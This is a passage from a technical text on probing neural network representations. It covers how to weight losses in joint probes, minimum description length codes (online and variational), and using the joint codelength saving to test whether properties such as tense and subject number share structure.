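1. Compute Xᵀyᵢ for each property, which on whitened inputs is proportional to the separate solution.
2. Put these vectors side by side in a matrix and find its r leading left singular vectors.
3. Set αᵢ to the length of property i's vector after projecting it onto those r directions.

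The algorithm is based on the idea that noise in one property's labels mostly points away from the directions the properties share. On ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, it raised the average area under the curve (a score for ranking positive cases above negative ones) by 0.4 percentage points over equal weights. In a second test, Wu and colleagues randomised a fifth of the labels for one disease in each of ten pairs, and the average gain was 1.0 point.

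However, this algorithm is close to circular when used to test for sharing. Suppose two properties have the same solution and a third property's solution is at right angles to it. At r = 1, the leading singular vector is the common solution, so the weights are 1, 1 and 0. A joint probe of width 1 then reaches a weighted loss of zero (if the labels have no noise). All three properties appear to share one direction because the third has a weight of 0 and doesn't affect the loss.

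### Hidden weights

Under squared error, a property's influence on the loss depends on how its labels are coded as well as on αᵢ, so setting every αᵢ to 1 doesn't by itself make the properties count equally. If tense is labeled +1 and −1 but subject number is labeled 1 and 0, the subject-number labels are half as far apart and their squared error is a quarter as large. Equal weights then act like weights of 0.8 for tense and 0.2 for subject number, the unequal case in the table.

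A property's effective weight also depends on how well a linear probe can predict it, because the labels enter Proposition 3 only through Uᵀyᵢ, which keeps only the part a linear probe can fit. If linear probes explain 90% of the variance in the tense labels but only 30% in the number labels, equal weights act like 0.75 and 0.25. A control task whose random labels are hard to fit will therefore take up little of the layer, even if its loss stays high.

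When the losses are sums over examples, dataset size acts as a weight. With 9,000 sentences labelled for tense and 1,000 for number, the weights are in effect 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging each loss over its own examples removes this weighting, but only if the mix of tasks in each batch doesn't bring it back. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) sets its weights purely by sampling. If 30% of the examples in an average batch come from one task, that task has a weight of 0.3. Shuffling two datasets of different sizes together therefore gives the larger one more weight, even if the researcher didn't intend it.

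Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, starts higher for properties with more classes. A probe that gives all C classes equal probability has a loss of log C, so a 45-tag part-of-speech property starts at 3.81 and a yes/no property at 0.69. With equal weights, part of speech would make up 85% of the initial total. But the size of a loss is a poor guide to its influence on the shared layer, because training updates that layer using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's weights. In *D2ML* (2026), a study of models for screening small molecules, one of three losses made up 82.2% of the total but only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms in the shared part of the network.

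When a joint probe's loss combines squared error with cross-entropy, the balance between them also depends on the units of the continuous label. If the probe predicts tense and sentence length, measuring length in characters instead of words changes the squared error by a large factor. In *TRACE* (2026), a model of heart recordings, one loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 and the other from 4 to 8. Scaling continuous labels to a variance of 1 removes the effect of arbitrary units, but good weights can still be far from equal. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026), which trains a network to classify birds by species and call type, uses weights of 1 and 17, tuned on validation data, as its fixed baseline.

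### Uncertainty weighting

Several methods set the weights during training. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, derived theirs from a probability model. They treat a continuous label as the network's output plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ₁. Up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood is then L₁/(2σ₁²) + log σ₁, where L₁ is the squared error. For a property with classes, they divide the class scores by σ₂² before converting them to probabilities, which gives approximately L₂/σ₂² + log σ₂, where L₂ is the cross-entropy. Training minimises the sum:

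L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The network learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other weights, as log σ² to avoid division by zero. A noisy property gets a large σ and so a small weight, and the log terms stop σ from growing without limit.

If L₁ and L₂ are averages per example, setting the derivatives with respect to σ₁ and σ₂ to zero gives σ₁² = L₁ and σ₂² = 2L₂. Each loss Lᵢ therefore has weight 1/(2Lᵢ), and the objective becomes ½(log L₁ + log L₂) plus a constant. Units no longer matter, since multiplying a loss by 100 only adds a constant to its logarithm.

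But the logarithm also gives more weight to whichever property is closest to a perfect fit. If linear probes can fit both sets of labels exactly in the example of the width-1 layer at cosine 0.6, the sum of the logarithms has no lower limit as one of the losses approaches zero. Training then tends to give the whole layer to one property, which leaves the other with 36% of its signal. In this symmetric example, the balanced direction is stable only if more than a quarter of each label's variance can't be explained by any linear probe. Uncertainty weighting can therefore hide real overlap, especially for the properties that probes predict best.

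The evidence from whole networks is mixed. Kendall and colleagues' method had a depth error of 0.533 pixels on small street-scene images when learning depth together with object classes, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weights they tried. But Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues found in *GradNorm* (2017) that the method's weights grew too large too quickly as the losses fell, and training deteriorated. *Focus on What Matters* (2026) notes that the method can also be sensitive to its starting values.

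### Gradient balancing

GradNorm, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed, works on gradients rather than losses. All weights start at 1, and each training step then does the following:

1. Compute each weighted loss's gradient with respect to the last shared layer (B, in a linear joint probe) and take its length.
2. Divide each loss by its initial value, then by the average of these ratios over all tasks. A result above 1 means that the task is learning more slowly than the others.
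3. Set each task's target length to the average gradient length times this result raised to a power, which the researcher chooses. A power of 0 makes all the targets equal.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the lengths closer to their targets, then rescale them so that they add up to the number of tasks.

With two properties and a power of 0, this rule doesn't determine a unique solution. At any optimum of the weighted loss, the two weighted gradients with respect to B cancel, so they have equal lengths whatever the weights are. The final probe therefore depends on the path training took.

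Other methods change the direction of each update, and *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes several of them. MGDA looks for a step that lowers every loss at once and stops when there is none. PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's gradient. ExcessMTL instead gives larger weights to tasks whose loss is further above an estimate of the lowest loss they could reach, according to the summary in *MAdam* (2026). This rule suits joint probes well because the separate probes already supply that estimate.

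### Do adaptive methods beat tuned fixed weights?

Chen and colleagues' own results already gave some reason for doubt. On indoor scenes, the error for labelling objects was 70.1 with equal weights and 67.8 with GradNorm, but fixed weights derived from a GradNorm run did slightly better, at 67.5.

Xin and colleagues then compared several adaptive methods, including GradNorm, MGDA and PCGrad, with a sweep of fixed weights. They trained translation models from English into two languages at once, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The training losses for every adaptive method fell on the curve produced by the fixed weights, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, fixed weights near 0.3 and 0.7 beat all the adaptive methods on test data. Xin and colleagues also showed that the choice of learning rate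 can distort such comparisons, since trying only three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed did.

Kurin and colleagues found that no specialised method consistently beat even equal weights, once the equal-weight networks had ordinary regularisation. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, disagree for harder problems. Their scores are average percentage changes relative to separately trained networks, so a negative score means that joint training did worse.

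| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, reconstruct another | −9.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.7 | −53.6 |

Fixed weights nearly matched the best method each time, but Gama and Grassi obtained them by averaging the weights an adaptive method had used. Fixed weights were also less stable, with one set for the molecules giving scores from about −50 to −95. On the digits, uncertainty weighting scored −13.7, worse than equal weights.

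Tuned fixed weights usually match adaptive ones, while equal weights can do much worse. All of this evidence comes from training whole networks for the best average performance, but a test of sharing must measure how performance on one property trades off against performance on the others. Sweeping fixed weights can trace this trade-off curve, whereas an adaptive method gives one point on it.

With three or more properties, even a full sweep of the weights can miss parts of the Pareto front. Hu and colleagues proved that, at width 1, fixed weights reach every point on the front if reversing the signs of some solutions can leave no two negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, this condition is also necessary. Two properties always meet it, but three solutions with pairwise cosines of −0.3 do not, because reversing one makes two of the cosines positive and leaves the third negative. One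 direction then captures 35% of every property's signal, but no fixed weights reach it. Equal weights capture more in total but leave at least one property with 22% or less. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern when predicting three forces in a robot arm. Almost all of their 100,000 random weightings fitted only one or two of the forces well, while MGDA found balanced solutions.

### Priorities that change with the budget

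The best weights also depend on the layer's capacity. When *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) trained networks of different widths on two image datasets, the best weight for one dataset was between 0.3 and 0.4 in narrow networks and between 0.1 and 0.3 in wider ones. Weights chosen at one width in a sweep may therefore work poorly at another.

Stiles and Wornell (2026) limited the number of bits a representation keeps about each input, rather than its width. They found an exact solution for normally distributed inputs and noise. If a property's labels are precise, the value of the first bits used for it is roughly its weight. Later bits are more valuable for a property whose labels support finer predictions, so a rare but precise property can overtake a common but coarse one as the number of bits allowed grows.

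Stiles and Wornell tested this on images of simple shapes. The horizontal position of the shape had a loss weight of 0.75 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 16, and the vertical position had a weight of 0.25 and a ratio of 256. They trained an encoder for both positions at 14 compression strengths, with three random seeds each. They then froze the encoder and trained new probes with equal loss weights, so that probe training favored neither position. At about 2.2 bits per image, the probes recovered roughly 2.3 bits about horizontal position and none about vertical position. At 8.4 bits per image, they recovered 3.7 bits about horizontal position and 4.6 about vertical position. The position with more recovered bits changed from horizontal to vertical near 5.3 bits per image in all three runs, as the theory predicted. Swapping the roles of the two positions reversed the effect.

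In a second experiment, Stiles and Wornell compared eight training objectives for compressing a frozen network's features of celebrity faces, such as reconstructing the features or predicting certain attributes. They judged each objective by how well probes could then predict four other attributes, including smiling and eyeglasses. In 9 of the 28 pairs of objectives, the one that was better at the lowest nonzero budget was worse at the highest. With a different compression method, this happened in 13 pairs. They note that they designed the position task to produce a reversal, and that such reversals may not be common in practice.

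In a linear width sweep, the ranking of properties can also change with width. Suppose the directions for tense and number have a cosine of 0.6, and a third property's direction is at right angles to both. With equal weights, a layer of width 1 captures 80%, 80% and 0% of the three signals. A layer of width 2 captures 80%, 80% and 100%, so the third property goes from worst to best. Comparing properties at a single width can therefore be as misleading as comparing them with a single set of weights.

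### Sweeping the weights

All of this argues for treating the loss weights as something to vary and report, like the width. For two properties, the procedure is as follows:

1. Remove the hidden weights. Code both sets of labels in the same way, use the same loss function, average each loss over its own examples, and scale each penalty by the property's weight.
2. At each width too narrow for both separate solutions, train joint probes with weights on tense from 0.1 to 0.9, including 0.5. Tune the learning rate for each setting and use several random seeds.
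3. Freeze B and refit each head on its own, so that the weights can act only through the shared layer.
4. Plot the held-out loss for tense against the held-out loss for number, one point per probe. Both losses should be unweighted, as codelengths also must be. Mark the losses of the separate probes on the same plot.
5. Repeat the sweep with a control task in place of subject number, to see what the curve looks like without sharing.
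6. State the conclusion together with the range of weights over which it holds.

With three or more properties, a sweep of the loss weights can miss balanced solutions. Runs that minimise the largest amount by which the joint probe's loss on any property exceeds the separate probe's loss can find some of these, so a few such runs are worth adding.

In the whitened example at width 1, properties with nothing in common give a total captured signal of 1 unit at every weighting. At cosine 0.6, the total is 1.6 units at equal weights and falls towards 1.36 as the weight on tense approaches 1. The conclusion that the two solutions overlap therefore holds at every weighting. But the claim that one direction captures at least three quarters of the signal for number fails once the weight on tense exceeds about 0.54.

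## Measuring how many bits one property costs

Held-out loss measures how well a trained probe predicts a property, but not how much the probe had to learn. For example, tense probes trained on two different representations can reach the same loss even if the first needed 100 labels and the second needed 10,000, because tense was much easier to read from the first representation. Codelength measures both the learning and the final fit, in bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) made it a practical method for probes.

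### Labels as a message

Suppose a sender has the representations of n sentences and their labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The uniform code, which involves no learning, uses log₂ K bits for a label with K possible values, so 1,000 binary tense labels take 1,000 bits.

If both sides have the same probe, the sender can use short codewords for labels to which the probe gives a high probability. The receiver can split a string of codewords without separators if no codeword is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use as their starting point, states that the lengths ℓ(y) of such codewords satisfy

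Σ 2^(−ℓ(y)) ≤ 1

The quantities 2^(−ℓ(y)) therefore behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution p gives a code in which label y costs about −log₂ p(y) bits. A label with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. Over a whole dataset, the total is

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the representation of sentence i. This is the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise in training, summed over the labels and taken in base 2. Software usually reports an average in natural logarithms, so the researcher has to multiply by n and divide by ln 2, which is about 0.693. Nobody needs to build the code, since the formula gives its length.

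But the receiver does not have the trained probe. A linear probe with enough weights can fit even random labels perfectly, so the formula would give 0 bits for 1,000 coin flips, even though the information about the labels is now in the probe's weights. A fair codelength has to account for that information too, and the online and variational codes do this in different ways.

### The online code

In the online code, also known as the prequential code, the sender never transmits the weights. Both sides agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its starting weights, the training procedure and the points t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n at which to divide the labels into blocks. They then proceed as follows:

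1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Both sides train a probe on all the labels sent so far. Since they use the same data and random seed, they get identical probes.
3. The sender encodes the next block with this probe, and the receiver decodes it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the codelength is

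L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. For example, suppose the sender transmits 1,000 yes/no labels in three blocks.

| Labels | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Nothing (uniform code) | 1.0 | 10 |
| 11–100 | The first 10 labels | 0.6 | 54 |
| 101–1,000 | The first 100 labels | 0.2 | 180 |
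| All | | | 244 |

The compression is 1,000 / 244 = 4.1. If a probe trained on all 1,000 labels could encode them in 180 bits, the other 64 bits come from encoding labels before the probe has finished learning. Each label after the first block is encoded by a probe that was not trained on it, so the codelength for these labels is a sum of held-out losses. Memorising labels therefore shortens the code only if it helps the probe predict later ones.

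Longer blocks make the code longer, because the sender keeps using an outdated probe. If the sender retrained after 500 labels and the new probe encoded the last 500 at 0.19 bits each, the total would fall from 244 to 239 bits. Voita and Titov first train a probe on 0.1% of the data, then retrain roughly each time the number of labels doubles. In total, the ten probes that encode blocks train on about as many examples as one probe trained on the full dataset.

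Early probes can also be overconfident. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can fit ten labels perfectly and then give new sentences probabilities close to 0 or 1. Suppose the labels are random and the probe always gives one of the two values a probability of 0.99. Half of the labels then take 0.01 bits each and the other half take 6.6, an average of 3.3 bits per label, where the uniform code needs 1. Regularisation reduces this problem. The sender can also use the uniform code for any block, using one extra bit to announce the choice.

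The receiver must also know any settings that the sender chose by looking at the labels. Sending the best of 50 settings takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits if the sender uses the same setting throughout. The codelength also depends on the order of the examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders.

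### The variational code

In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe explicitly. The simplest way is a two-part code, which sends the weights first and then the labels. If a linear probe has 4,096 weights of 32 bits each, the weights alone take 131,072 bits, far more than the probe could save on 1,000 labels.

Most weights do not need that much precision. The variational code therefore describes each weight by a distribution rather than a single value. Both sides agree on a prior α over the weights, and training finds a distribution β that minimises

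L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

The first term is the divergence of β from the prior, which is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The second is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

Suppose the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Moving the mean to 1 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. Moving the mean to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes 1.2 bits, and a weight that keeps its prior distribution takes none. The formal justification is the bits-back argument. The sender can use bits from another message to pick the weights at random from β, and the receiver can later recover those bits, so they don't count towards the total.

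Voita and Titov use a prior that favours switching off whole neurons, so training also shows how large a probe the property needs. The online code is easier to implement because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

In an ideal case, the variational and online codes have the same length. The evidence is the probability of all the labels, averaged over the prior on probes. The variational codelength is at least −log₂ of the evidence, and equals it when β is the exact Bayesian posterior. An online code also has this length if it sends one label at a time and predicts each by averaging over the posterior given the earlier labels, because the product of those predictions is the evidence. Real probes do not meet these conditions, so the agreement between the two codes needs testing.

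### Part-of-speech tags against random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each distinct word has a random tag. The training set had 950,028 words. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the real tags and the second for the random ones.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online codelength (kilobits) | Variational codelength (kilobits) |
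|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags, yet their code is almost twice as long. The probe can learn an arbitrary tag for each word, but it needs many more examples or more weights. After the variational code switched off unneeded neurons, the layer-1 probe for real tags had 55 and 35 neurons left in its second and third layers, while the probe for random tags had 272 and 260.

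The control task had a compression of 9.9 at layer 1, compared with 53 for the real tags, so a compression of almost 10 can come from memorising words.

Voita and Titov also report that codelength, unlike accuracy, was stable across ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags always had the shorter code. At layer 1, the online codelength for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. For the control task, however, it ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits, and narrower probes generally had longer codes. Joint probes often have a narrow shared layer, so a property with little regular structure may need more bits simply because the layer is narrow.

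*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) supports a more cautious view of stability. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used model evidence to compare representations on 28 tasks. The best probe varied with both the task and the representation, and they concluded that a single fixed configuration might be misleading. They instead choose the architecture and weight decay separately for each representation.

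The two codes also sometimes rank layers differently. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's layers on seven tasks. For labelling named entities, the variational code was shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), but the online code was slightly shorter at layer 2 (26 against 27). The same reversal occurred for classifying relations between words, the task with the fewest examples. A small difference that appears in only one code is weak evidence.

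### Which baseline to use for compression

Compression depends on the baseline as well as on the probe. Suppose 90% of sentences are in the past tense and 10% in the present. A code that ignores the representation and uses only these frequencies needs

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits per label

This is a compression of about 2.1 compared with the uniform code, although the representation has contributed nothing. The frequency code is therefore a better baseline whenever the classes are unbalanced. If the 1,000 labels in the worked example had this split, the frequency code would need 469 bits. The online code, at 244 bits, would then save 225 bits, a compression of 1.9 instead of 4.1.

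Compression ratios can also give a different impression from the underlying bits. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random ones and probed for part of speech again, on a larger dataset. The online code needed 462 kilobits with the word embeddings, 294 with the first random layer and 192 with the first trained layer, which correspond to compressions of 24.5, 38.5 and 58.8. The random layer therefore achieves 41% of the trained layer's gain over the embeddings when measured by compression, and 62% when measured in bits. Both figures are correct, but bits are easier to interpret when the question is how much a representation saves, and unlike compressions, they can be added across properties.

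### What codelength can show about mutual information

Like a probe's average loss, codelength gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a property and the representation. If H is the entropy of one label, so that the frequency code takes about nH bits, and I is the mutual information per label, then

nH − E[L] ≤ nI

In the worked example with balanced classes, the code saves 1,000 − 244 = 756 bits. If this is typical of samples of that size, the representation carries at least 0.756 bits about each label. The true value may be higher, because the codelength includes extra bits from learning the probe and from the probe's own error.

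Mutual information and codelength can give very different results. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plan. Without the key, a probe would need an extreme amount of computation to use that information, so its codelength would be close to that of the frequency code. This is an advantage of codelength when testing for sharing, because the aim is to find out how easily a probe can extract the properties.

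### How the number of labels changes the ranking

Codelength measures how many bits it takes to encode a particular number of labels, so the better of two representations can change as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a parity task. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and a fixed string s selects some of its positions. The label is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 otherwise. One representation is the label itself, flipped with probability α, and the other is the raw input x.

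The noisy label is useful immediately but never becomes more accurate. With α = 0.1, using it to encode the labels always takes at least 0.47 bits per label. The raw input doesn't help at first, because the labels look random to a learner that doesn't know s. But each label gives one linear equation about s, and after d independent equations, a learner that solves them can predict every further label exactly. With d = 100, using the raw input to encode the labels takes about 100 bits in total.

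Encoding the first 50 labels takes about 23 bits with the noisy label and about 50 with the raw input. The totals are equal at around 213 labels, and after 1,000 they are 469 bits with the noisy label and 100 with the raw input. The comparison assumes a learner that can solve the equations, which a linear probe can't do.

Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal on ELMo with the part-of-speech task. The codelength at layer 1 was 14% longer than at layer 0 with 461 examples, but 43% shorter with 474,838. On images of handwritten digits, the best of three representations with 60 examples was a compressed code learned from the digits themselves, but with 31,936 examples it was a layer from a network trained on photographs.

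They propose two measures that depend on a target loss ε instead of the dataset size. Let L(i) be the expected loss on new examples of a probe trained on i labels. Surplus description length adds up the loss above the target:

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε)

Epsilon sample complexity is the smallest number of labels n for which L(n) ≤ ε. In the worked example, a target of 0.2 bits per label gives a surplus of 10 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.4 = 44 bits. The sample complexity is at most 100, because the probe trained on 100 labels reaches the target. With a target of 0.1, none of the probes reaches it, so the researcher can report only that the surplus exceeds 144 bits and that 1,000 labels are too few.

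The main advantage of setting a target is that it shows when the data are insufficient, whereas plain codelength always produces a ranking. With 461 part-of-speech examples, no ELMo layer reached the target Whitney and colleagues set. With the larger dataset, layer 1 reached it after about 238,000 examples and layer 2 after about 475,000, but layer 0 never reached it.

However, the choice of ε can also change the ranking. In the parity task, a target of 0.5 bits favours the noisy label, but a target of 0.4 bits rules it out. The same ε is a much stricter standard for a property with 45 classes than for a yes/no property. A simple precaution when testing for sharing is to compute the codelengths at several dataset sizes and see whether the conclusion changes.

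### Is the extra cost really the cost of the probe?

In the worked example, the online code took 64 more bits than a probe trained on all the labels. Voita and Titov interpret this difference as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. Three papers from 2026 show that this interpretation needs care.

Yang and colleagues point out that the online code encodes only labels, not weights. The receiver still ends up with the trained model, so the bits must describe it in some form. They define regret as the length of the online code minus the number of bits the trained model needs to encode the same labels. They prove that expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights when the model fits its training labels almost perfectly. The probe in the worked example still needs 180 bits for its training labels, so the theorem would not apply to it.

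*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the subtraction as a heuristic. Both codelengths are upper bounds on the length of the shortest description, and their difference need not be a bound on anything. The paper also compares the subtraction with a code that describes the trained model explicitly. The subtraction typically gave a result several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

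Donoway and colleagues replace the training loss with the loss on new examples. Their measure, excess description length, is the online codelength minus n times the final model's held-out loss. It differs most clearly from regret when the labels are random. Suppose a wide linear probe can fit 1,000 coin flips perfectly, but its predictions for new ones stay close to 50%. The online code takes about 1,000 bits and the training loss is 0, so the regret is about 1,000 bits, even though the probe has learned nothing it can use on new sentences. The held-out loss is about 1 bit per label, so the excess description length is about 0.

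In the original example, if the final probe had a held-out loss of 0.19 bits per label, the excess would be 54 bits instead of 64. Donoway and colleagues note that any such figure also depends on the training procedure. A higher learning rate might improve the final probe but make early predictions worse. The total codelength is better defined than its division into parts, so it is safer to compare.

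### Phonological features and other recent uses

Astrach and Pinter (2025), in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, used the online code to study networks that inflect words, for example by turning "hug" into "hugged". They trained networks on phonetic transcriptions in seven languages, then probed for phonological features such as voicing, which distinguishes "b" from "p". Each feature could be plus, minus or irrelevant. When they shuffled the labels as a control, every compression fell below 1.0, as one would expect from a probe that sometimes assigns high probability to wrong labels.

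In the networks' embeddings of single sounds, compression was highest for length in Hungarian, where nearly every sound has a long and a short version. Vowel harmony, a rule that makes the vowels in a word agree, had high compression in the encoder's output, where each sound's vector also depends on its neighbours. However, networks trained only to copy words did at least as well as the inflection networks on the single-sound probes. The high compressions therefore don't show that the networks learned these features because they were trained to inflect words.

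Astrach and Pinter weighted each label's loss by the inverse frequency of its class. If the weights average 1, a probe that ignores the representation can do no better than the uniform code, so class imbalance alone no longer produces compression. But the weighted sum is not the number of bits needed to send the actual labels, and the bound on mutual information no longer holds for those labels. They also oversampled the data threefold. If copies of an example fell into different blocks, the probe would have trained on some of the labels it later encoded, which would raise the compression. Removing duplicates before dividing the data into blocks avoids this.

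*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) adapts the code to study a time-series model. It updates a single probe as new batches arrive, mixing in older examples, instead of retraining at every step. It also sets a useful standard for controls: random labels should take at least as many bits as the uniform code.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested methods that score how much each word in a prompt influenced a model's answer. They measured how well the scores predicted whether the model had answered from the prompt or from memory. They reported online codelength in bits per label alongside an estimate of mutual information, because the mutual information estimate does not penalize complexity and is prone to overfitting. The two measures showed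 similar trends.

Checking the online code directly requires labels whose true description length is known. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) constructs such labels for a language model, using rules that contain 4, 64, 128, 256 or 512 bits of information. The online code put the five sets in the correct order, but its estimates were between 1.1 and 3.5 times the true values. This result required letting later blocks fall back on the untrained model whenever that gave a shorter code. If the errors for two properties differed this much, the ratio of their codelengths could be wrong by a factor of about three, even if their order was correct.

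## Comparing one joint code with several separate codes

Codelengths are in bits whatever the property, so a researcher can add the codelength for tense to the codelength for subject number and compare the total with the codelength of a joint probe for both. The difference is the joint saving:

S = L₁ + L₂ − L₁₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are the codelengths of the separate probes, and L₁₂ is the codelength of the joint probe. A positive saving means the labels take fewer bits when one probe learns both properties, which is evidence of shared learning.

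Before codelengths were used for probing, *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Mahmud and Ray, 2007) proposed measuring the information that one task contains about another by conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object from another. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the joint saving serves as a practical substitute. L₁₂ − L₁ is the extra codelength needed to send number once tense has been sent, and the saving is L₂ minus this extra length. Codelengths are only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, so the saving can be too high or too low. For example, poorly trained separate probes make it too high.

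### Two sources of a joint saving

Each codelength is the sum of a data cost D, the bits that the labels would take with the fully trained probe, and a probe cost M, the extra bits for learning or describing that probe. The saving then splits in the same way:

S = (D₁ + D₂ − D₁₂) + (M₁ + M₂ − M₁₂)

The data codelength can fall if the labels depend on each other. For an ideal code that uses the true probabilities, the reduction is n times the mutual information between the two labels given the representation. To use this dependence, a probe must predict one label from the other. For example, the number head could take the tense label as an input, or a single head could have four classes, one for each combination of labels.

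Such a code can save many bits even if the representation contributes nothing. In the correlated sample from the first section, the tense and number labels agree in 90% of sentences. A code that ignores the representation needs 1 bit for each tense label but only 0.47 bits for the number label that follows, which saves 531 bits over 1,000 sentences. Balancing the labels doesn't remove every dependence between them. Suppose an automatic parser supplies both labels, and in a random 10% of sentences it picks the wrong verb and gets both labels wrong. Even a perfect probe then needs 0.47 bits per label. But the tense label and the representation together reveal whether the parser made a mistake, so an ideal code could send the number label with no extra bits.

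Independent heads rule out savings of this kind. In the joint probes described so far, each head uses only the shared layer's output, so the probability of a pair of labels is a product:

p(tense, number | h) = p(tense | h) · p(number | h)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the joint codelength is the bits for tense plus the bits for number. A linear joint probe can't fit the labels better than the best separate probes, so it needs at least as many bits to encode the labels. Any reduction in total codelength must therefore come from using fewer bits to describe the probe.

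Even with independent heads, correlated labels can make the joint code shorter than the separate codes. In the two-coordinate example, the line h₁ + ½h₂ predicts tense perfectly. The best logistic head on this line needs about 0.85 bits per number label in the balanced sample, but only 0.25 in the correlated one. A joint probe of width 1 has about half as many weights to learn as two separate probes, and when the labels are correlated, it loses little fit by using one direction for both properties. With few sentences, the bits it saves on learning can easily exceed the bits it loses on fit. The labels therefore need to be balanced even when the heads are independent.

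### A saving of 18 bits

In the example from the previous section, the online code sent 1,000 yes/no labels in 244 bits. Suppose the labels for tense and subject number each take 244 bits, or 488 together. Suppose also that a joint probe trained on the first ten sentences does slightly better than the separate probes on the next 90.

| Sentences | Separate: bits per label | Separate: total for both | Joint: bits per label | Joint: total |
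|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 11–100 | 0.6 | 108 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 101–1,000 | 0.2 | 360 | 0.2 | 360 |
| All | | 488 | | 470 |

The joint saving is 18 bits, or 3.7%. If the researcher adds 9,000 sentences, and both kinds of probe encode the new labels at 0.2 bits each, the totals rise to 4,088 bits for the separate probes and 4,070 for the joint probe. The saving is still 18 bits, but that is now 0.4%. The percentage depends on the size of the dataset as much as on sharing, so it means little unless the researcher also reports the bits and the number of sentences.

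The saving is easier to interpret as a share of the bits used to learn the probes. If the trained probes need 180 bits for each property, as in the previous section, then learning took 128 bits with separate probes and 110 with the joint one, a reduction of 14%. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a simple model as one that needs few examples to learn. By that definition, the two probes are somewhat simpler when learned jointly.

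Large blocks can hide this saving. Yang and colleagues note that the original online code retrains after every label, and that researchers usually choose larger blocks to reduce computation. If the first block had contained 100 sentences instead of ten, both codes would have sent 200 labels uniformly and the other 1,800 at 0.2 bits each, for a total of 560 bits each and no saving. The early blocks should therefore be small, and the joint and separate probes should use the same block boundaries.

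### How large the saving should be

Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, calculated the benefit of learning several tasks together when they really do have a common part. In his model, each of n tasks has a parameters of its own, and all of them use the same b further parameters. An ideal Bayesian learner with m examples of each task pays about ½ log₂ m bits per parameter, so the totals are:

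- separately: n(a + b) · ½ log₂ m
- jointly: (na + b) · ½ log₂ m

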